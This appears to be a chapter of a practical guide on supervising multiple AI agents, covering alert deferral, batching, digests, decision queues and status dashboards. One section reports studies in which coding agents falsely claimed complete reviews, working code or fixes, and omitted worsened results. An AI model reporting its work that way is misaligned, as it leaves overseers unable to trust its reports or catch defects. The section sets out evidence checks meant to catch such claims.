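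Horvitz and colleagues calculated these effects from logs without holding back any real alerts, so the numbers don't show whether the two people would have worked better. The results also depend on what counts as free. If a developer's rule covers only the code editor, the software treats her as free whenever she opens a browser, even to look up the function she is about to write. Real breakpoints in demanding work are probably much further apart than 43 seconds. But Ines can use the same method by logging her busy periods and the agents' requests for a week, then calculating how many alerts each limit would have moved to a better moment.

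### Choosing the limit

Achlioptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, show how to calculate the best limit. Their formula uses three quantities:

- *f(t)* is the loss from seeing the alert t minutes late.
- *c* is the cost of interrupting the person while busy. Interrupting a free person costs nothing.
- *g(t)* is the probability that a person who was busy when the alert arrived is still busy t minutes later.

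The expected total cost of a limit of t minutes is

W(t) = g(t) × (c + f(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × (−g′(s)) ds

The first part applies if the person stays busy up to the limit, and it includes both the interruption and the full delay. The second part applies if the person becomes free earlier, at some time s, and it includes only the delay until s.

Suppose breakpoints are *memoryless*: they arrive at an average rate of λ per minute, and the time already waited doesn't help predict the next one. Then g(t) = e^(−λt), and the change in cost from waiting slightly longer is

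W′(t) = e^(−λt) × (f′(t) − λc)

The cost falls as long as f′(t), the loss from another minute's delay, is less than λc. A finite limit can be best only at a moment when f′(t) rises past λc.

Earlier examples assumed that an interruption takes one or two minutes. Now suppose Ines is tracing a difficult bug, and she loses 10 minutes if interrupted while busy and 2 if interrupted at a breakpoint. The extra time lost by interrupting her while busy, *c*, is 8 minutes. Breakpoints arrive every 8 minutes on average, so λ is 1/8 and λc is 1. In each minute of waiting, Ines has roughly a one-in-eight chance of reaching a breakpoint, which would save her 8 minutes, so waiting a minute saves her about one minute on average. The software should therefore hold the alert as long as another minute's delay does less harm than losing one minute of her time.

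If every minute of delay does the same harm, a time limit on waiting for a breakpoint doesn't help. Suppose Ines loses half a minute for each minute of delay, and 15 minutes have passed without a breakpoint. The next breakpoint is still 8 minutes away on average and she is still losing time at the same rate, so waiting is as worthwhile as it was at the start. If she loses more than a minute for each minute of delay, the software should interrupt her immediately.

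A limit makes sense when delay becomes more expensive over time. Suppose an agent has made a doubtful assumption and other agents are building on it, so that the cost per minute is 0.1 times the number of minutes waited. The cost reaches one minute per minute after 10 minutes, which is the best limit. The formula gives these results for different limits, with the unavoidable 2 minutes added to the total:

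| Limit | Alerts that reach a breakpoint | Average delay | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: interrupt immediately | 0% | 0 min | 10.0 min |
| 5 min | 46% | 3.7 min | 7.1 min |
| 10 min | 71% | 5.7 min | 6.6 min |
| 20 min | 92% | 7.3 min | 7.2 min |
| Hold until a breakpoint, however late | 100% | 8.0 min | 8.4 min |

Ines doesn't have to find the best limit exactly. Any limit between 5 and 20 minutes adds at most about 40 seconds per alert compared with the best one, while interrupting immediately adds over three minutes.

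### A blocked agent, a damaging one and a deadline

Ines would give up about 3 seconds of her time to save a background agent from a minute of idleness. That ratio is 0.05, far below 1, so a question from one blocked agent should wait for a breakpoint. An immediate interruption would be worthwhile only if at least twenty agents were waiting for the same answer.

In theory this alert needs no limit on how long it waits, but a generous one would help if the software misses Ines's breakpoints or the question becomes more urgent than expected. With a limit of 30 minutes, only about 2% of alerts would still be waiting when it expired, and Ines would lose an average of 11 seconds more per alert than with no limit.

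Now suppose an agent is merging customer records incorrectly in a database that other people use, and each minute it continues adds 5 minutes of repair work. Waiting for a breakpoint would save Ines 8 minutes but give her an average of 40 minutes of extra repair work, so the software should alert her at once. If the software can pause the agent safely, it should do that first, because Ines will need time to notice the alert and act on it. Pausing may also remove the urgency if nobody is using the incorrect records in the meantime.

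Some losses grow slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, a pattern that Achlioptas and Horvitz analyse. The cost per minute rises above λc and later falls below it, and only the first crossing can be the best limit on waiting. The software has to compare the expected cost of using that limit with the cost of waiting for a breakpoint however long it takes.

The cloud machine that deletes unsaved work after an hour of inactivity is an extreme case. If the work is worth two hours of Ines's time, the software should hold the alert until she reaches a breakpoint. If she hasn't reached one shortly before the deletion, it should interrupt her while she still has time to save the work. If the work is worth only 5 minutes, interrupting her would do more harm than losing it. Once the work is gone, the alert is no longer urgent, because responding quickly can't bring the work back.

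All of this assumes breakpoints are memoryless, which Achlioptas and Horvitz regard as a simplification. Someone who has been concentrating for half an hour may be about to finish, or so absorbed that the next break is a long way off. If Ines's breakpoints come only every 40 minutes when she is absorbed, each minute of waiting saves her 8/40 = 0.2 minutes instead of 1. The blocked agent should still wait, but the agent whose delay grows more harmful over time should now wait at most 2 minutes. Following the formula would then mean interrupting her earlier just when she is most absorbed, unless she also raises the interruption cost for such periods.

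### Detecting breakpoints

Software can only hold an alert for a breakpoint if it can recognise one. Iqbal and Bailey distinguish three sizes, with examples from programming:

- *Fine*: switching from editing code to compiling it.
- *Medium*: moving from one source file to another in the same project.
- *Coarse*: leaving the programming task for something unrelated, such as a media player.

Interruptions are less disruptive at coarser breakpoints, but those occur less often. To notify the user, a program sends Oasis a request stating the kind of breakpoint to wait for and the longest acceptable wait. For instance, an email program might request the next fine breakpoint within five minutes. A program can also request the coarsest breakpoint within a given time. In that case, when a fine or medium breakpoint occurs, Oasis estimates from past intervals whether a coarser one is likely before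 the time runs out, and waits if it is.

To detect breakpoints, Oasis keeps a 30-second history of mouse, keyboard, window and application events. Every few seconds, it compares this history with learned patterns. For these, Iqbal and Bailey recorded six people programming or working on diagrams and had 12 observers mark the breakpoints in the videos.

When Iqbal and Bailey tried the system on six new people, it agreed with them on the location of only 43% of breakpoints in programming and 40% in diagram editing. It was even worse at telling the three sizes of breakpoint apart. They then trained it to detect breakpoints without classifying them, and it found 59% in programming and 52% in diagram editing.

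They tested this version on 16 students, who worked for about two hours on a programming or diagram task and received 16 notifications each. Oasis delivered some immediately and held others until the next breakpoint, an average delay of about 90 seconds. Holding them reduced reported frustration by 20% and the time to react to a notification by 25%. Participants preferred to get notifications about their current task while they were still working on it, and general news after they had left it.

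It is encouraging that even an imperfect detector helped, but the test was small, and lower frustration and faster reactions don't show that people did better work. The limit on waiting should also be shorter when a detector misses breakpoints. If software finds a random 59% of Ines's breakpoints, the detected ones arrive every 13.6 minutes instead of every 8. Each minute of waiting then saves her only 0.59 minutes, and the best limit in the example above falls from 10 minutes to about 6.

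Offices provide better evidence that detecting concentration can protect people from interruptions by colleagues. alexriosme describes FlowLight, a desk lamp that uses keyboard and mouse activity to signal when a developer is concentrating. In a field study with more than 400 participants, it reduced interruptions by 46%. Colleagues who saw the lamp could still decide that something was urgent, whereas software that holds agents' alerts needs a rule for deciding which ones are urgent.

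### How people postpone alerts themselves

Software doesn't need to detect a good moment to interrupt if the recipient chooses one. For *Snooze! Investigating the User-Defined Deferral of Mobile Notifications*, Weber, Voit and colleagues released a free Android app that lets people postpone a notification for a set length of time or until a particular hour. They analysed a year of data from 295 users, 129 of whom postponed a total of 1,191 notifications after the day they installed the app.

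When people chose a duration, they most often chose five minutes (29% of choices), followed by an hour (17%). Of the notifications people postponed, 39% were postponed more than once, and one was postponed 18 times. The median time between a notification's first arrival and its final return was about four and a half hours, and 79% of notifications returned for the first time on the same day. People who install such an app may postpone more than others do, so the figures are a better guide to the delays people choose than to how often people in general would postpone notifications.

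Weber and colleagues also had 16 people use the app for a week and then interviewed them. Many were waiting until they could act on the message. One had to ask his wife before he could accept an invitation, and another wanted to read something at home on a larger screen. Others were working and did not want to switch context, but feared forgetting the message. The delays were so much longer than the 43-second busy periods at Microsoft because a person can be free to read a message without being ready to deal with it.

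For Ines, "after I have spoken to the designer" may therefore be more useful than "in five minutes". While a blocked agent waits for her answer, the software can have it continue with any work that doesn't depend on that answer. If she keeps postponing a question, it probably lacks information she needs or should go to somebody else.

Postponing alerts by hand also has drawbacks. The alert has already interrupted the person once, and it may do so again when it returns. Some participants found that replying to a short message took no longer than postponing it. If Ines has read a question and can answer it in five seconds, she shouldn't postpone it. One participant also worried about postponing too many notifications to the same hour and suggested an evening overview instead, which is a form of batching (see the next section).

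### When AI assistants interrupt programmers

Research on breakpoints mostly used email, news and similar messages. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI assistant that suggested code quality improvements unprompted. Fifteen professional developers used it in their normal work for five days, during which it made 229 suggestions.

Vaughan (2026), in *Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, reports that developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a boundary in their work, such as just after a commit, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task. They therefore engaged with at most 38% of the mid-task suggestions, which is at least 14 percentage points lower than the rate at boundaries.

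Timing may not explain the whole difference in engagement. A suggestion after a commit can refer to finished code, while one made midway may concern code that the developer was about to change anyway. Good timing was also not enough to make every suggestion welcome, since developers did not engage with nearly half of those made at boundaries.

The developers could ignore these suggestions without holding anything up, because the assistant did not need an answer. When an agent does need one, dismissing its alert can leave it blocked all afternoon unless the question stays visible.

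### What differs with agents

Holding an agent's request leaves a machine idle, while holding an email only tries the sender's patience a little. The queue calculation for Ines's three agents gives a rough estimate of the effect. If each request waits 8 minutes on average for a breakpoint, she answers 5.4 requests an hour instead of 7.1, and 1.8 agents are working at any moment instead of 2.4. In return, she can concentrate on something else. If she answered every agent at once, seven interruptions an hour at 10 minutes each would add up to more than an hour, so she could not do demanding work of her own.

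Agents also create no social pressure to reply quickly. In Iqbal and Horvitz's study, participants answered 71% of chat alerts within 15 seconds but only 41% of email alerts, and some explained that with chat a person was waiting. As alexriosme points out, an agent does not mind waiting, and the supervisor can decide when its messages arrive.

When Ines has no main task and spends an hour only on her agents, her breakpoints come between one agent and the next. She doesn't need software to detect them, because she can take the next request from a list whenever she finishes one. A new request still shouldn't interrupt her while she is reviewing code, since she could lose track of what she has checked. A message about the same code can be an exception if it would change her review, such as news that the agent has withdrawn the branch. The email experiment suggests that a related message is no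 less stressful than an unrelated one, but without it she would waste time reviewing the wrong version.

Software that manages agents can often detect breakpoints more directly than Oasis could, because it records when Ines sends an instruction, approves a plan, commits code or closes a review. These events are clearer signs that she has finished something than a pattern of mouse movements. Kuo and colleagues found developers more receptive just after a commit. The software can also detect when she is typing a reply to another agent and hold new alerts until she has sent it.

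The software has much less information about work outside its own windows. While Ines reads a printed document or thinks through a design, her computer looks idle, so the software may interrupt her. A button that marks her as busy would solve this if she remembers to use it, but the time limits should still apply in case she forgets to switch it off.

More complete monitoring would detect more breakpoints but reduce privacy. Iqbal and Horvitz shortened window titles and recorded only certain keystrokes to protect privacy. In the Gallup interview, Mark favoured technology that signals when people are open to interruption, as long as it doesn't reveal too much about what they are doing. To hold Ines's alerts, the software only has to detect whether she is busy, and it can do that on her own computer without giving her employer a record of her day.

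## Batching alerts and writing digests

Bounded deferral moves each alert to a better moment, but Ines still gets them one at a time. *Batching* means delivering alerts together at set times, such as noon and five. She gets fewer interruptions and knows when to expect them, but her agents may sit idle for longer.

### Experiments with phones and email

*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 237 smartphone users in India. After a week of normal use, an app delivered each person's notifications on one of four schedules for two weeks: immediately, hourly, three times a day (at 9:00, 15:00 and 21:00) or never. Participants could still open any app to check for messages. Each evening they answered questions about their day, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

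| Average | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | 37 | 46 |
| Felt interrupted | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Felt stressed | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Felt productive | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Felt anxious | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

People who received notifications in three batches a day felt less stressed and rated themselves more productive than people with normal delivery, by roughly half a standard deviation. With hourly batches, the only reliable difference was that people felt less interrupted. Fitz and colleagues compared more than two dozen measures without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few differences may be due to chance. They excluded another 108 people who answered too few surveys, about equally many from each group.

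The results for email are weaker. In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, Kushlev and Dunn (2015) asked 124 adults to check their email as often as they could for one week and only three times a day for another, in random order. Participants averaged 12.5 checks a day in the unlimited week and 4.7 in the limited week. Their average daily stress was 1.55 in the unlimited week and 1.46 in the limited week, on a scale from 0 to 4. Looking back on each week as a whole, they rated the two as equally stressful and felt no more productive in one than in the other. Kushlev and Dunn recruited people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email and had some freedom in when to read it.

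In *A Pace Not Dictated by Electrons*, Mark, Voida and Cardello (2012) cut 13 employees of a research organisation off from new email for five days. The average time they spent in one window before switching rose from 76 to 132 seconds, and heart-rate monitors indicated less stress. Colleagues still told them about critical messages in person. But the group was small, and everyone had their normal email days first, so something other than the loss of email might explain the changes.

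Mark and others later followed 40 office workers for 12 days and found no evidence that batching email reduces stress, according to *Email Makes You Sweat* (Akbar, Bayraktaroglu and colleagues, 2019). To try to explain the conflicting results, Akbar and colleagues gave 63 people in a laboratory 50 minutes to write an essay and answer eight emails, which arrived either all at once or about four minutes apart. A thermal camera measured perspiration around the nose as a sign of stress. Batching made no difference to stress on average, but it was more stressful for people who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and react strongly to stress. It did not affect the number of errors in the essays.

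For a month, some teams at a Dutch financial company limited email to three sessions a day while others carried on as usual. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* (Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger, 2022) reports that the teams that limited email had fewer interruptions and felt less exhausted at the end of the month. The benefit was greatest for people who received a lot of email and for those who believed nobody expected an instant reply. It had disappeared two weeks later, but by then employees were free to go back to their old habits. Only 53 of the 112 selected employees completed the end-of-month survey.

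Ines resembles the people who benefited most from batching, because she gets many messages and agents do not expect instant replies. It is reasonable for her to try it, but given this evidence, she may not feel much better. The experiments also did not measure what senders lost by waiting, which is the main drawback of batching when the senders are agents.

### Why receiving nothing can raise anxiety

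People who received no notifications felt least interrupted, but they were more anxious than those with normal delivery and concentrated no better. Fitz and colleagues attribute the anxiety to fear of missing out, which accounted for it statistically. A second trial, *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), tested switching notifications off for a week with 205 participants. This increased fear of missing out and had no effect on how often people checked their phones, how long they used them or how productive they felt.

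Fear of missing out can't fully explain why people who received no notifications became more anxious, because people who received three batches a day reported about as much of that fear without becoming reliably more anxious. One difference is that people with batches knew at 14:00 that the next one would come at 15:00, while people who received nothing had to check to find out whether they had missed something. They also couldn't change the app's settings, and Fitz and colleagues suggest this made them more anxious.

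With agents, silence is even harder to interpret. It may mean that all is well, that a session has stalled or that the notification software has crashed. So a digest should arrive at its set time even when there is nothing to report: "13:00. All six sessions checked. Nothing needs your attention." Urgent alerts must still come through between digests, and Ines should be able to check on her agents whenever she likes (see "Building a status dashboard").

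### What batching does to agents

Suppose Ines runs six agents with the usual 20-minute runs and 4-minute answers. If she checks on them once an hour, each agent works for 20 minutes and is idle for most of the other 40. She gives 6 answers an hour, compared with about 12 if she answers each request as it arrives.

A backlog can recover most of this loss. Each agent gets a second task, independent of the first and in a separate workspace. When the agent needs an answer on the first task, it saves its question and starts the second. After an hour, Ines finds two questions from each agent, or 12 in total.

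| Arrangement | Answers per hour | Agents working, on average | Ines's free time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, answered as requests arise | 12 | 4.0 | 11 min, scattered |
| Six agents, answered once an hour | 6 | 2.0 | 36 min in one piece |
| Six agents with two tasks each, answered once an hour | 12 | 4.0 | 12 min in one piece |
| Three agents, answered as requests arise | 7 | 2.4 | 32 min, scattered |

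The hourly rows assume that every run lasts exactly 20 minutes. If run lengths vary as randomly as in the earlier queue calculation, some agents will still be working when Ines checks on them, and others will have run out of tasks early. She would then give closer to 5.6 and 10 answers. Giving each agent a third task would make up the difference.

In the second and fourth rows, six agents that get answers hourly do slightly less than the three Ines runs now, but she gets 36 uninterrupted minutes for her design document. If an idle agent costs almost nothing, this may be a good trade even without a backlog.

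A backlog restores output but does not speed up any single task. A task that needs three answers takes about an hour and a half if Ines answers six agents as requests arrive, and three hours if she answers hourly. In the second case, she also has twelve unfinished tasks instead of six, and their changes are more likely to conflict.

The schedule that worked best for phone notifications, three rounds a day, would work poorly for these agents. In an eight-hour day, Ines would give six agents 18 answers, compared with 97 if she answered requests as they arose. Giving the agents more tasks while they wait would not help much, because six agents working nonstop would produce 18 questions an hour and Ines can answer at most 15. Three rounds a day make sense for agents that work for hours before they need her.

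### Completions and questions

Completions are the easiest events to batch because Ines can choose an agent's next task before it finishes the current one, but she can't answer a question until the agent asks it. Completions can also be distracting. In *AI agent attention shattering*, the developer duymelinck compares the ping for a finished job to pings from chat and email. With more than four agents, he felt growing pressure to check whether they were done.

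Reviewing finished work also takes concentration, so it helps to set aside a fixed hour for it. But a completion should not wait for that hour if other agents need the change, or if the agent has no next task and would sit idle, as it does after asking a question.

A question can wait in a batch if it comes with a default, which is what the agent will do if nobody answers. Suppose an agent asks whether a customer export should include blocked customers, and says it will leave them out unless Ines decides otherwise by 15:00. She can easily reverse this, so it does no harm if she is in a meeting and misses the deadline. For cases on her always-ask list, the default must be to do nothing.

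Ines could therefore use these rules:

- Completions wait for a digest two or three times a day.
- Questions with a safe default go into the next digest, and the default takes effect at the stated time.
- Other questions wait for her next breakpoint, or for an hourly round if the agent has another task.
- Events in the interrupt-now class never wait for a batch.

### What belongs in a digest

A digest has to be much shorter than the work it covers. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that one user request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. Eight requests in a night would produce about 25,600 words, which would take an hour and 42 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

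Even three agents can produce more than people can follow. In *Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems*, Kitano, Carlson and colleagues (2026) deployed three concurrent research agents for six weeks. According to Long and colleagues' summary, users could not manage the "overwhelming information", so Kitano and colleagues sorted the agents' traces (records of their actions) into categories to make them easier to understand. This single deployment does not establish which categories work best. For a digest, the most practical way to sort is by what the reader has to do.

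The digest should open by stating the period it covers and accounting for every session, so that the reader notices if one is missing. Five parts follow this opening.

1. **Decisions needed.** Each entry states the question, the options and what each would cost, the agent's default, when it takes effect and what work has stopped in the meantime. For an important choice, the agent's recommendation should come after the evidence.
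2. **Results.** Each entry gives the outcome in a sentence or two, with a link to the evidence and a note of anything the agent did not check.
3. **Failures and abandoned attempts.** Ines needs to know what the agents tried, why they stopped and whether anything remains to clean up. Otherwise she may ask another agent to try the same thing tomorrow.
4. **Assumptions.** Each entry names the assumption, the alternative and the work needed to change it.
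5. **What runs next.** This gives her a chance to stop a run before it starts.

An empty part of the digest should read "none", because otherwise Ines cannot tell whether nothing failed or failures went unreported. The amount of detail should depend on the risk. Long and colleagues point out that a change to a database's structure and a corrected typo call for different levels of detail, so the digest should give the first a paragraph and the second a line.

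### Two sample digests

Ines has left five research runs going overnight to find out whether a new model would improve her search page. In practice, each item in square brackets would be a link.

*Tuesday 18:30 to Wednesday 07:00. Five runs: three finished, one failed, one abandoned.*

- *Decision: which model should go into the longer test? The small model put the right page in the top three for 324 of 400 queries and takes 40 milliseconds per query. The large one managed 336 and takes 210. Your limit was 100 milliseconds. Default from 10:00: the small model. [Results for every query]*
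- *Results: the current search managed 296 of 400. Each model ran once, so the difference of 12 queries between the two models may be chance. Not checked: speed with many users at once. [Commands and output]*
- *Failed: the medium model ran out of memory three times and produced no results. [Error log]*
- *Abandoned: rewriting queries before the search. On the first 100 queries it found 61 pages, and the current search found 75. [Partial results]*
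- *Assumption: misspelt queries count like any others. There are 38. Leaving them out takes one setting and 20 minutes of computing.*
- *Next: the chosen model on 2,000 queries, starting at 10:00, for about three hours.*

A digest of coding tasks has the same parts but different evidence.

*Wednesday 09:00 to 13:00. Four sessions: one finished, one abandoned, one blocked, one working.*

- *Decision: should the customer export include blocked customers? Leave them out, or include them with a mark. Default from 15:00: leave them out. Only the export is waiting. Changing this later takes one line. [Draft of both versions]*
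- *Result: 14 new payment tests, each comparing an exact amount. The full suite passes on the delivered version, and three tests fail when a price calculation is deliberately wrong. Not checked: refunds in foreign currencies. [Changes] [Test output]*
- *Abandoned: upgrading the PDF library. Tables lost their borders in both attempts. The project is unchanged. [Comparison of pages]*
- *Assumption: the export writes dates as 2026-12-09. Changing the format takes one line.*
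- *Next: the search session continues with its speed tests, due by 14:00. The upgrade session has no next task.*

Ines can deal with either digest in a few minutes, except for reviewing the tests, which she can do during her review hour by following the links.

### How a summary can mislead

A well-organised digest can still be wrong, and agents often claim to have done more than they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Runs with such claims were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted.

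*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared final reports with records of the work. All nine unsupported reports claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. With only 21 cases, up to about 13% of such reports could still be inaccurate, but Ines can reasonably spend most of her checking time on claims of success.

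In four of the nine cases, an agent said its code worked although the final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program worked in both test cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash recorded four cases in which its final version had made results worse, but left them out of its report. A digest compiled from the agents' reports would repeat these errors, probably in more confident wording.

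*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a false report that would be hard to spot in a summary. An agent said it had fixed the initialisation of a database, but its routine discarded every command meant to set the database up. The study is a good source of examples, but it leaves out false claims that nobody noticed, because it started from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error.

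A pull request's description, often the first thing a reviewer reads, can mislead in the same way. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents write these descriptions without human oversight and could spread misleading explanations on a large scale.

A research digest can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an agent tries 20 search methods that are no better than the current one, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck. The chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the digest reports only that one, Ines sees a promising result. If it also lists the other 19 attempts, she knows to repeat the test on new data.

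She can require specific evidence for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Evidence | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | Test output and a fingerprint of the tested code that matches the delivered version | Tests of an earlier version |
| The agent reviewed all 30 files | A list of opened files from the session log | Files that the agent never opened |
| The bug is gone | A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new | A change that has no effect |
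| The database is ready | A list of its tables after initialisation | Commands that did nothing |
| A source supports the finding | The relevant passage and a link | Invented or irrelevant sources |
| One method is better | Results of every run, including abandoned ones | Picking the luckiest run |

Where possible, software should collect this evidence from the logs and the finished work instead of asking the agent for it. The digest should mark any claim without evidence as "not verified". Even good evidence has limits. For example, a log can prove that an agent opened a file but not that it examined the contents properly.

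Ines will not open every link. If one of ten claims is false and she checks two at random, she has a 20% chance of finding it. Automatic checks should therefore cover every claim they can, such as the claim that the tested and delivered versions match. She can then read the evidence for the claims that would do the most harm if they were false.

### A decision queue

A digest covers a fixed period, but some of its questions will still be open when the next one arrives. A *decision queue* keeps them in one ordered list until the supervisor deals with them. Each digest can then show the top of the list instead of repeating old questions in a new order.

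*How I'm fighting the AI Brain Fry* (Kuhne, 2026) describes a queue Kuhne built after he found himself switching between 20 threads. Each task is a text file stored in git, a system that records every change to a project, beside the code it concerns. An agent works through the tasks in cycles, researching new ones, building those a person has marked as safe, running the tests and checking what is already live. For sensitive code, it works on a separate branch and asks first. Only Kuhne releases anything to users.

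A script collects everything that needs his judgement into a prioritised list he calls his owner inbox. He reads it on a web page that the system rebuilds every cycle. Each task has a review page that explains what the agent built and why, and his verdict goes back into the task's file. The queue survives if a session dies, because everything important is also stored outside the chat window.

Kuhne takes one item, reads its context, decides or requests an action, and puts it back in the queue before opening another. He considers putting it back the most important step, because he no longer has to keep the task in mind. The queue also gives the agent other tasks to work on in the meantime, so batching wastes less of the agent's time. Kuhne still finds the work exhausting but no longer feels distracted or lost. His account shows that one person can work this way, but he gives no measurements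 of how much he gained.

He does not explain how his script sets priorities. A standard rule from scheduling theory is to divide the time lost per minute of delay by the minutes an item takes, and to start with the highest result. Suppose Ines has a 30-minute review and a one-minute question from an agent. Each minute of delay loses her 0.5 minutes on the review and 0.05 minutes on the question. The review scores 0.5/30 = 0.017 and the question 0.05/1 = 0.05, so she should answer the question first. This delays the review by one minute, but the agent gets its answer half an hour earlier. Items with a deadline need separate treatment, since a low score could leave them waiting until the deadline has passed.

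Kuhne names two remaining problems. The first is that some tasks keep repeating without progress because they need a decision that only he can make. If the choice is reversible, a default would let the agent continue; otherwise, the agent should wait for him to decide. The second problem is loading a task's context, which he wants to take one minute instead of twenty. If each decision then takes 4 minutes, he could make 12 an hour with one-minute loading, compared with 2.5 an hour with twenty-minute loading.

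## Building a status dashboard

Ines gets digests at set times, but she sometimes wants to know how her agents are doing in between. Without an overview, she has to open every session to find out. A status dashboard lists all sessions and their current state on a single screen.

At a glance, it should answer four questions: which agents need her, which have finished, which have stopped making progress, and what each one is for. At 9:35 on the morning described earlier, it could have looked like this:

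| Session | State | Details | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a PDF export library | Needs you | May the project use a paid licence? | 13 min |
| Fix the search page | No progress | Test suite still running; it normally takes 3 min | 11 min |
| Write payment tests | To review | 14 new tests, all passing | 5 min |

After one look at this screen, Ines could have answered the licence question and started the database six minutes earlier than she did.

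Sessions that need the supervisor's attention are at the top of the dashboard, each with one line of detail, and everything else is a click away. Each session's name describes its purpose, because a name like "fix tests" will mean little to her the next day. Every alert from a session should include that name, so that she doesn't have to search for the session that sent it.

### States and the evidence for them

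An event happens once, and Ines can miss the banner. A state stays on the screen until something changes it. Six states cover the five kinds of event:

| State | What puts a session there | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Ines sends an instruction, and the expected signs of work keep arriving | Any of the events below |
| Needs you | The agent or one of its subagents posts a question or permission request | The agent receives the answer and continues |
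| No progress | A command overruns its time limit, a step keeps failing, or expected output does not appear | New evidence of work, or Ines stops the session |
| Failed | The process ends with an error, and automatic retries do not help | Ines restarts the session or gives up the task |
| To review | The agent reports that it has finished | Ines accepts the result or sends a correction |
| Done | Ines accepts the result or gives up the task | Nothing, unless she reopens it |

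If several states apply to a session, its row should show the one that most needs the supervisor's attention. For example, a session with three busy subagents and one waiting for permission belongs under "needs you".

"Needs you" and "to review" can look alike, because in both cases the agent has stopped and is waiting for a person. Anthropic separates them in the data Claude Code provides for scripts. A session that has finished its turn is marked "done", while one marked "blocked" always needs something from the user before it can continue.

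Work moves from "to review" to "done" when a person accepts it. In Claude Code, a session's icon turns green when its task finishes successfully. The icon for the payment tests session would have been green at 9:30, although four of the tests were nearly worthless.

The dashboard should also show why a session failed, because different failures need different fixes. Suppose Ines shuts down her computer while a Claude Code session is running. The session later appears as failed if it last made progress within the past 48 hours, and as stopped otherwise. Nothing is wrong with the task, and she can resume it with a short reply. But a session that failed because the disk is full will fail again until she frees some space.

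Some agents sleep between scheduled runs, such as one that checks a website every hour. In *Show armed /loop state on Agents Window session status indicator*, a post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, samkaplan asks for a separate indicator for this state after having to keep opening chats to check that the schedule was still active. Claude Code gives such sessions their own icon and a countdown. Ines doesn't need a seventh state if the row reads "next run 14:30" and changes to "no progress" when nothing happens at 14:30.

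Colour should show urgency, not state, if red is to mean the same thing as in Ines's alerts. Claude Code shows a red icon for every session that ended with an error, whereas Ines would make a full disk amber. One colour can also cover different situations. According to Anthropic, a yellow pull request number can mean that checks are still running, checks have failed, or someone still has to review the changes.

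### How "working" hides a problem

A dashboard that wrongly shows an agent as working can be worse than none, because Ines has less reason to check the agent herself. OmryA reported in *Glass UI* that when a Cursor subagent paused to ask for permission, the session kept showing its animated "working" indicator, so the subagent could wait indefinitely unless somebody happened to open the session. Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and later announced a fix in version 3.16.

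In the meantime, the staff recommended a sound and a desktop notification. OmryA replied that these alerts didn't identify which session was waiting, so people with several sessions still had to click through them all. The staff also suggested approving the commands in advance. But OmryA had deliberately kept the riskier commands off the approved list, so the requests that went unseen were the ones that most needed human review.

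A live process can also be misleading, because even a hung test suite has one. In Claude Code, the shape of a session's icon shows whether its process is running, and the colour shows its state. The shape helps Ines tell whether a reply will get an immediate response. But a session that was mid-response when the computer went to sleep can come back unresponsive, and Claude Code restarts it when the user opens it.

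New status text does not prove that an agent is making progress. While a Claude Code session works, its row shows what the agent reports it is doing, updated from its recent output no more than once every 15 seconds. During long turns, a small language model also rewrites the summary every few minutes. The text could therefore keep changing while an agent repeats the same failed fix.

The time on the row doesn't reveal a stall either, because it counts from the start of the session. At 9:35 the search session's row would have shown 35 minutes, which is normal for a bug fix, whereas eleven minutes on a test run that usually takes three is clearly too long. A useful row therefore shows either the current step, with how long it has lasted and how long it usually takes, or the time of the last file change or test result. The earlier section on alerts describes how software can detect a stall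 from this evidence.

The opposite error wastes less time but can contribute to alarm fatigue. A November 2026 thread on Cursor's forum was apparently about an orange "needs input" dot on a chat that had already finished.

Ines can check a new dashboard with a few throwaway sessions. One agent asks a question, another starts a subagent that needs permission, a third runs a command that does nothing for half an hour, and a fourth finishes normally. She also kills a fifth session's process. If the dashboard shows the wrong state for any of them, she knows which rows to check by hand.

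A reply box on the dashboard can also mislead Ines. In Claude Code, she can answer an agent's question from a preview panel, but according to the November 2026 manual, a reply typed there does not answer a permission request. The message waits in a queue, and the agent stays blocked until she opens the session and answers the request. The dashboard should therefore keep the session under "needs you" until the agent continues, even if she has already sent a reply.

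A stalled agent may never receive new messages. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says that a new instruction to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, takes effect after the current tool call. If that call is a test run that never ends, the instruction presumably never takes effect, and Ines has to stop the session. Claude Code also queues ordinary replies to a working session, but a reply containing only "/stop" ends the session at once.

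### The three parts of ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to support the practices they had found in their 14 interviews. It runs in a browser beside Copilot, and the agents stay in their usual terminal windows. It has a planner, a log and a dashboard.

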